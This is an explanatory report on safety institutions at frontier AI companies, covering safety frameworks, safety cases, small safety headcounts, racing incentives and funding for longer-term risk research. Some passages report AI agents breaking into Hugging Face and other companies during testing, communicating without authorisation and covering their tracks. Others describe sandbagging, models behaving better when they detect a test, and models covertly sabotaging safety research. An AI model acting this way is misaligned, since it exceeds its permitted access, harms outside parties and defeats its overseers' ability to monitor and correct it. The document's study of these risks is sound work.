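# Safety institutions inside AI companies: why they are weak, who funds the research, and what a mandate would involve

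## What is a safety institution inside an AI company?

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time is usually called a *frontier model*, and a company that trains such models is a *frontier developer*. Frontier developers also do much of the work of finding out whether their models are dangerous, since they have the models before anyone else does, and they employ specialists to do it. How much harm those specialists can prevent depends a good deal on their position in the company.

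A *safety institution* is a standing body inside an AI developer with its own remit, resources and reporting line for preventing harm from the developer's models. A company can have a *safety team*, meaning staff whose main job is to research, test for or reduce the risks of its models, without having a safety institution.

An AI company might have ten researchers who study *alignment*, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend. If they discover that the company's next model behaves better when it recognises a test than when it doesn't, they might write a memo to the head of research, who also has a launch date to meet. The company may then delay the launch or go ahead on schedule, and neither choice breaks any rule. Half of the ten researchers may be moved to product work the next quarter.

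If the same memo goes to a body that must sign off on every release, the launch waits until the body signs or somebody with higher authority overrules it on the record. The body has a written remit listing the decisions that need its signature, has its own budget, and reports to the board of directors. Its members may well understand alignment less deeply than the ten researchers do, but they have a formal role in the decision.

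Real bodies can fall in between. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on each covered release and makes a recommendation. Management appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore has a remit and a place in the procedure, unlike the ten researchers, but no veto.

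Management can rearrange teams even more easily. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety. On either account, management set the reporting lines and could change them.

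### Four functions

Proposals for safety institutions give them some mix of four functions.

The first is research into dangers that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI's list of these includes *sandbagging* (a model performing differently on a test than it would in real use) and a model's ability to undermine the safeguards around it. Testing is narrower, because staff try to find out what a particular model can do. OpenAI combines automated tests, which are easy enough to repeat as releases become more frequent, with slower "deep dives" that may bring in human experts.

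The oversight function is then to act on the results. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose conditions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, for the earlier decision of whether and how a company should use a powerful model internally. Together they would combine technical monitoring with human review.

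The last function is checking the overseers. *Internal audit*, a unit independent of management that tells the board whether risk controls work, can do some of this. Outsiders can too, including *embedded evaluators*, people who work for an outside body but are based inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. Both aim to provide *assurance*, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's controls work as claimed. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and has promised them some of the internal resources its own researchers use. It described longer-term embedded work as a later step.

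Giving all four jobs to the same ten people would be a mistake, because whoever designed a test is badly placed to certify that it was good.

### Three lines, frameworks and safety cases

Many industries divide this kind of work by the *three lines model*. The first line is the people who build the product and own its risks, which at an AI company means research leads and product managers. The second line helps them manage those risks, and also monitors and challenges how they do it. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on the other two. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies might adopt the model, which spread through finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, three quarters of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Beyond this popularity, there is little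 evidence for the model. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and no public sign, as of 2022, that the AI labs had adopted it. Of the critics' several complaints, the most serious for AI seems to be that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this. The problem is likely to be worse at a frontier developer than at a bank, because the developer's first line runs the models and understands them best.

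A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the earliest from September 2023. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and it is one of OpenAI's four outside evaluators. Under most of these policies, if tests show that a model has a certain capability, the company must put certain protections in place before it goes further. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development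 as well, and its policy is to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. But the developer writes the policy and can revise it, so these conditions may not bind it firmly. In its 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the document after a model named Astra had come close to that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold. The 2025 text also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that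 OpenAI admits this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. A framework is worth more if the person making that judgement has no stake in the launch.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof from testers, who would otherwise have to find a reason to stop, to the developer, who has to argue for going ahead. For example, a developer might claim that an AI agent can do no damage during training because it works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. The safety case would split this into smaller claims (the sandbox blocks every outside connection, the agent cannot find a way round the block, and staff would notice if it did) and attach evidence to each, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out. A reviewer can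 then challenge the weakest claim. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already had much of this structure in 2025, since they match each route to severe harm with safeguards, evidence of how well those work and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to the next stage. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so it matters a great deal whether the reviewer has the authority to reject it.

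### Who can advise, decide or block

OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive answer to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, now named the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. OpenAI discloses less about the advisory group. The 2025 framework names neither its members nor its chair, and in November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves unclear how many are.

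Anthropic's arrangements have changed with successive versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and provides for published Risk Reports and external review of them. An earlier version committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.0, some decisions need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in choosing directors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this requirement applies if the case for going ahead rests partly on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

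The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show a pledge to halt in each company's framework, as METR classified it in December 2025. Such a pledge is less informative than a named body with the power to halt, because it does not specify who may give the order.

| Company | Body or pledge | Formal power | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advise; members not named | OpenAI |
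| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Decide | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Block a release | Delaware Department of Justice |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve or refuse, where the case rests partly on marginal risk (version 3.0) | GovAI |
| Google DeepMind | Pledge with conditions for halting deployment and development | Block; holder unclear from the pledge alone | METR |
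| Meta | Pledge with conditions for halting deployment and development | Block; holder unclear from the pledge alone | METR |
| xAI | Pledge with conditions for halting deployment, none for development | Block deployment; holder unclear from the pledge alone | METR |

AI companies set up most of their safety institutions by choice. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

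### Longer-term risks, and why some come before release

Much of these bodies' work concerns what researchers and funders call longer-term risks, three in particular. The first is *loss of control*, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The second is AI help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, chiefly biological and chemical ones. The third is AI that automates AI research. OpenAI sets its Critical level for this third risk at a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company argues that, at that speed, new capabilities could appear faster than its oversight practices could identify and address the risks.

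Companies' frameworks cover different risks. On METR's list, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control or automated research, both of which Google DeepMind's covered.

"Longer-term" is a slightly misleading label, because it suggests that the danger starts well after launch. The danger from weapons does depend largely on who gets access to the model, so release matters a lot, as does theft (eleven of the twelve frameworks have measures to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system). Stix and colleagues explain how the other two risks can arise before the public has heard of the model. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the developer has a strong reason to use its newest model for research first. The internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than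 a public one would. If that model were covertly pursuing its own goals, it could be helping to build its successor, or even replacing the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

This is a scenario about future systems, and the paper acknowledges that the public knows very little about how companies use their models internally. Still, it implies that a safety institution whose authority begins on launch day would act too late for two of the three risks. OpenAI's rules only partly address this problem. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models, but the risk process in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies to externally released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

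In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company that hosts open-source AI, while OpenAI was testing them. Over that summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its work with frontier models and tightened its controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. California has since sued the company, citing the break-in as one of 80 incidents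 that the state says showed a loss of control.

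## Why are safety teams small and weakly rewarded?

After the incidents of summer 2026 and the Californian lawsuit that followed, OpenAI has good reasons to employ many people to prevent similar incidents, and its rivals have most of the same reasons. Yet safety staff make up only a few per cent of the workforce at frontier developers, according to the best available estimate, which is rough. The pressures that keep safety teams small are easier to establish than the teams' exact size.

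### Counting safety work

In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI developers how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so she had Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimate the number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, gives the estimate as 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

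Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It tried to count generously, including fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws), and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". It probably still missed some staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many of its staff spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI.

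The breakdown by company is less reliable than the total. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures came from the same count as Anthropic's 119, only about 50 people would be left for Google DeepMind, which seems low for a company with thousands of employees, so they may well come from a different source. The overall finding that safety teams are small is more reliable, because even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, their share of the workforce would be less than 7%.

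A 2025 tally of the AI safety field counted about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, roughly 600 of them in technical research, a number that had been growing by about 21% a year. The tally covered organisations that focus on AI safety, and its figures for the large developers were guesses based partly on their published research. It listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, a third of the number Glass.ai found there less than a year later. Growth may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably due to different definitions.

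There is no agreed definition of safety work. It can include studying whether models deceive their testers, blocking requests for bomb recipes, protecting model weights from thieves, and training models to follow instructions more faithfully. The last of these is both alignment research and product development. A company that wants to look careful can count all four, while a critic who worries mainly about loss of control might count only the first.

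Counting publications avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*, Finke (2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety, capabilities or other, by title. Safety's share of the output had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

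Readers who commented on Finke's study gave reasons to doubt the comparison. The collection left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where many of its safety posts appear. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share of its papers but has little to do with how it divides its work on language models. Developers also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so a company can raise safety's share of its publications by keeping its other research secret.

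Job postings give some idea of where the companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans*, found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's in early March 2026, up from 17% and 18% a year before. All research roles together made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They did not count safety separately, but the research figures presumably include most vacancies for safety researchers. Job postings are weak evidence about current staff, and one posting might lead to ten hires or none.

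All of these methods count people or the documents they write, and those counts will matter less as AI systems do more of the research. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Code is a poor proxy for research, but if ten safety researchers can each direct a hundred AI agents, computing power may limit them more than their number does.

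Computing power is also a much larger expense than safety staff. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If each of the 119 safety staff counted by Glass.ai cost the company $2m a year (a guess), the total for those six months would be about $120m, a little over 1% of the computing bill. The company could easily afford to double its safety staff, or it could keep the same staff and halve their computing power. An outsider looking only at staff numbers would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team, but Mint reports that it dissolved the team within a year.

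A small team can also be large enough. A core team of about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned the company's chief executive a Nobel Prize. Whether 3.4% is too little depends on how much harm additional safety work would prevent, and on who would otherwise suffer it.

### What a firm can lose

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, started from the ordinary reasons for companies to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties. They expected all three pressures to be weaker in AI than elsewhere. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated model is, and the developer and the regulator may not be able to either. Many of the people hurt by an accident will never have bought anything from the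 company. Economists call this a *negative externality*, meaning harm to people outside the transaction, such as a pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed. With AI, those people may include some who haven't been born yet.

A court also can't take more from a company than the company owns. Askell and colleagues note that if this limit caps what a catastrophe would cost the company, we should expect the company to give catastrophes too little weight.

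An example with invented numbers shows that the gap can be large. Suppose a safety team costs $0.5bn a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would cause $10tn in damage by 0.02 percentage points (0.0002). The developer is worth $1tn, and the accident would wipe it out.

- Value of the team to society: 0.0002 × $10tn = $2bn a year
- Value of the team to the firm: 0.0002 × $1tn = $0.2bn a year

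Net of its cost, the team makes society $1.5bn a year better off but shareholders $0.3bn a year worse off. A board that cared only about shareholders would therefore close the team.

With these numbers, the firm breaks even on the team only if it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points a year, while society breaks even at 0.005 points. A team whose effect lies between those figures is worth having for society, but a profit-maximising firm won't pay for it. The firm's threshold is ten times society's because the accident costs ten times what the firm is worth.

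Growth narrows the gap somewhat, since a more valuable firm has more to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports estimates that Anthropic could be worth up to $2tn when it goes public. In the example, a firm worth that much would value the team at $0.4bn, which is still less than the team costs. Anthropic also warns, in the prospectus it filed for the share sale in October 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", and no share price is high enough to cover existential losses.

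The example overstates the firm's financial incentive to prevent an accident by assuming that the accident would ruin the developer. If investigators could not trace the harm to a particular model, the developer might lose very little. But the example also leaves out motives other than profit. A disaster could harm executives and shareholders along with everyone else, and most people would rather not cause one even if they could afford to. Askell and colleagues treat the pure profit-seeker as a worst case and don't find it a plausible description of real companies.

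The law gives Anthropic's directors some room to act on such motives. As Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, the company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The directors could therefore fund the team in the example without breaching their duties. But the general duty to balance interests doesn't require them to fund it, and they decide how much to spend.

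### Racing

A developer may also skimp on safety because it is worried about losing to a competitor, even if a disaster would hurt it as badly as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

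Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is large, the teams' abilities tend to be far apart, so dropping a few precautions rarely changes who wins.

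Armstrong and colleagues looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*.
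- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. That costs it ε/*n*.

Teams go on trimming for as long as the gain is bigger than the cost. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, safety settles at one half, and half of all such races end in disaster. With five teams it settles at one fifth, and four fifths of the races do.

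How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take bigger risks because they need to in order to compete. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risk when the runner-up is close behind. The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* = 2, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

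| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and so does having more teams in most circumstances. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Frontier developers sell access to their models and advertise their test scores, so the real industry is probably closest to the right-hand column.

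I would not read the percentages as forecasts of anything, and neither would a sensible board.

In the model, there is one race with one finish line, and safety work always slows developers down. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, learn from small failures, and sometimes find that safety work helps them. The theoretical model applies most directly to how they trim safety work. At each step, a developer weighs a definite loss of position against a small additional risk, and it knows that its rivals are making the same comparison.

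Askell and colleagues describe the resulting race to the bottom as a *collective action problem*. Every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. Let *a* be a company's payoff if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If it believes that the rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better by being careful when

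*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose, with invented payoffs again, that *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1. The company should then be careful if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. If fines or lawsuits reduce the payoff from being the only careless company to 2, the chance that the rival will be careful only has to be above one in three. But if that payoff rises to 5, the company does better by being careless, however much it trusts the rival. This is why Askell and colleagues recommend changing the payoffs as well as building trust, for instance by reducing what a company loses if it alone is careful.

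Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, and they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they concede that the advantage may be smaller than people assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

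AI developers seem to believe in that advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Competition doesn't determine every decision, though. The Indian Express, citing the same prospectus, reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

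### Launches, shares and credit

These pressures shape deadlines, pay and promotions inside the company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $5.6bn a month. If postponing a new model by a month cost the company even 5% of one month's revenue, the loss would be $280m. The people deciding when to launch can see that this is more than the safety team in the earlier example was worth to its firm in a year.

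The benefit of caution is much harder to see. The team in the example lowers the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points a year, so over ten years it has about one chance in 500 of having prevented one. Otherwise, the company's history would have been the same without the team. A manager who judges people by results therefore can't tell an excellent safety team from a useless one, whereas an engineer who shipped a popular feature can show the promotion committee usage figures.

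Some safety work reduces revenue. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, Mint reports. That would be roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn of the $33bn it took in over the first nine months. Some of those customers were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to remove them. But a team that catches an ordinary paying customer breaking the rules reduces the company's sales.

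Shares also give employees a stake in the launch. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10m a year. To stop people leaving for one rival, the company reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2m and additional equity of $20m or more. Employees with shares have the same lopsided incentives as the firm, because their shares can multiply in value if the launch goes well but can only fall to zero if it ends in disaster. This includes safety researchers who own shares, so a delay they recommend may reduce their own wealth.

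These figures don't show that safety researchers earn less than their colleagues. Many of them could switch to ordinary model development, so their pay probably can't fall far behind. Also, not everyone with shares wants to maximise their value. Anthropic's seven founders each plan to sell about $250m of stock in the public offering, but they have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

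Former employees have described this pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", in a letter that Mint quotes. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because she feared that advertising would push the company to maximise engagement. A former xAI employee claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. People who resign or talk to reporters are hardly a representative sample, since contented employees seldom speak out, but their complaints are consistent with the companies' incentives.

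### Where safety pays

Safety also brings commercial rewards, some of them substantial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". This is plausible, since a model that follows instructions faithfully is both safer and easier to sell. A bank that runs thousands of tasks a day through a model will notice if the model makes things up, so large customers can overcome some of the ignorance that Askell and colleagues worried about. The Indian Express reported that, by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year.

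Failures that reach customers cost a company money directly. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may discover a model's capabilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Testing before release is cheap by comparison, so a safety team that finds this kind of problem early can justify its budget on financial grounds alone.

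Recruitment may be an even stronger reward for safety, because researchers are scarce and can leave without waiting for an accident. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic to attract researchers. A year later, Nolan reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire: engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and at Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Anthropic also attracted people with a popular product, flexible working and more freedom for researchers, and SignalFire's figures don't show how much each attraction mattered.

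Existing staff have some leverage too. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their employees will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported in October that elite researchers were leading a revolt within their companies. This leverage is limited because recruits respond to a company's reputation for safety, which can differ from what the company does, and because they tend to want shares in the firm that wins.

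Insurance could in principle show the financial value of prevention. If an insurer charged less for better safeguards, even a small reduction in risk would produce a yearly saving that the safety team could point to in the budget. This would work for accidents small enough for insurers to cover. But a large enough harm, as Askell and colleagues point out, may exceed what the company and its insurer could pay together, and an insurer that can't pay for the worst case has no reason to charge for it.

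These rewards work best for harm that is quick, visible, easy to trace and not too expensive, and that falls on people who have a contract with the developer. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files will hear about it the same day. The three longer-term risks that safety institutions mostly exist to prevent fit this description less well.

Market incentives only partly protect against the use of AI to make weapons. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, the developer would face lawsuits and regulatory action, so it has a strong selfish reason to block the obvious requests. But once an attack is bad enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one costs it nothing more, so it has little financial reason to pay for additional safeguards that matter only for pandemic-scale attacks.

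Work on preventing loss of control is even harder for customers to reward. They do punish developers whose models ignore instructions, so developers have a reason to make models behave well where customers can see them. But customers can't reward a developer for checking whether a model behaves differently when unobserved, because an honest model and a deceptive one look the same to them. And when a company uses a new model only internally, there are no customers to complain.

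Commercial incentives work against safety teams when it comes to automated AI research. If a developer believes it will lose to rivals unless it automates its own research, a safety researcher who wants to slow that work is asking the company to risk its business for the sake of people who mostly aren't its customers.

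## How do governments and philanthropy fund research on longer-term risks?

Research into loss of control benefits everyone, including the rivals of the developer that pays for it, so each developer has a reason to fund too little. Governments and philanthropists fund some of the shortfall. Donors expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and their funding now far exceeds the public grants for this work, at least those whose amounts are known.

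### Public money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, employs researchers and gives grants. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Some of UK AISI's in-house work studies the risk that AI systems will corrupt the research meant to control them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants at a simulated frontier developer and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

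AISI's first grant scheme gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects to protect infrastructure and public systems from the effects of AI. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, is larger and aims more directly at longer-term risks. It began with £15m and reached £27m in February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants.

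Some of that £27m is private money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, along with several charities and bodies from Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total.

The funding is also less predictable than research groups would like. In February 2026 the science ministry, DSIT, promised a second round for that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, AISI was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university that had hired someone in the hope of a second grant would have needed another source of money for the salary.

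A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), *formal verification* (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), and how such methods would fit into society. Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a large language model, so this research is a long-term bet that a company with a launch next month is unlikely to make.

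Canada funds some alignment research through Britain's Alignment Project. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme gave four Canadian researchers grants under the project, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of them are fellows.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's nearest American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, Granted, a company that helps people find grants, puts NIST's AI funding at $55m for the 2026 fiscal year. The money supports measurement science, security evaluations and standards that let AI agents work together. Better measurement would also help with longer-term risks, but counting the whole sum as alignment research would be a stretch.

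American public money also reaches the field through the military. The Army Research Laboratory helped pay for *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an outside attempt to reproduce the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The other backer was the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a philanthropic fund that tries to fill urgent gaps quickly.

### Private donors

The biggest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that its compiler last revised around August 2026, lists $400m of AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025 and projects $1bn for 2026. The compiler calls many of the digest's numbers best guesses. The 2025 figure covers only grants Coefficient has made public, and includes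 a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

Earlier figures for the same donor depend heavily on definitions. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12m of its 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight work. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled entry and so a weak source, gives $28m for technical safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, and about $50m for AI safety as a whole. Without the evaluations and benchmarks, the $28m falls to about $9m, which is close to Transformer's count. Part of the apparent rise to $400m in 2025 probably also comes from a change in what people were counting, though much of it must be real. In 2025 Coefficient also opened a roughly $40m call for technical safety research.

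Other donors are much smaller and have different priorities. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on where to give, and directed more than $60m in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Few companies would pay for research into these measures. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10m into AI safety in 2025, mostly for academics. According to the bulletin, its wider AI portfolio leans towards making AI more capable and useful.

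The OpenAI Foundation is new to giving on this scale, and it controls the company whose models it is supposed to make safer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the foundation had committed $25bn to health research and "AI resilience" without saying how quickly it would spend the money. *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation promised to give $1bn that year across all causes, up from $7.6m in 2024. The bulletin guesses that about $250m of this will go to AI safety.

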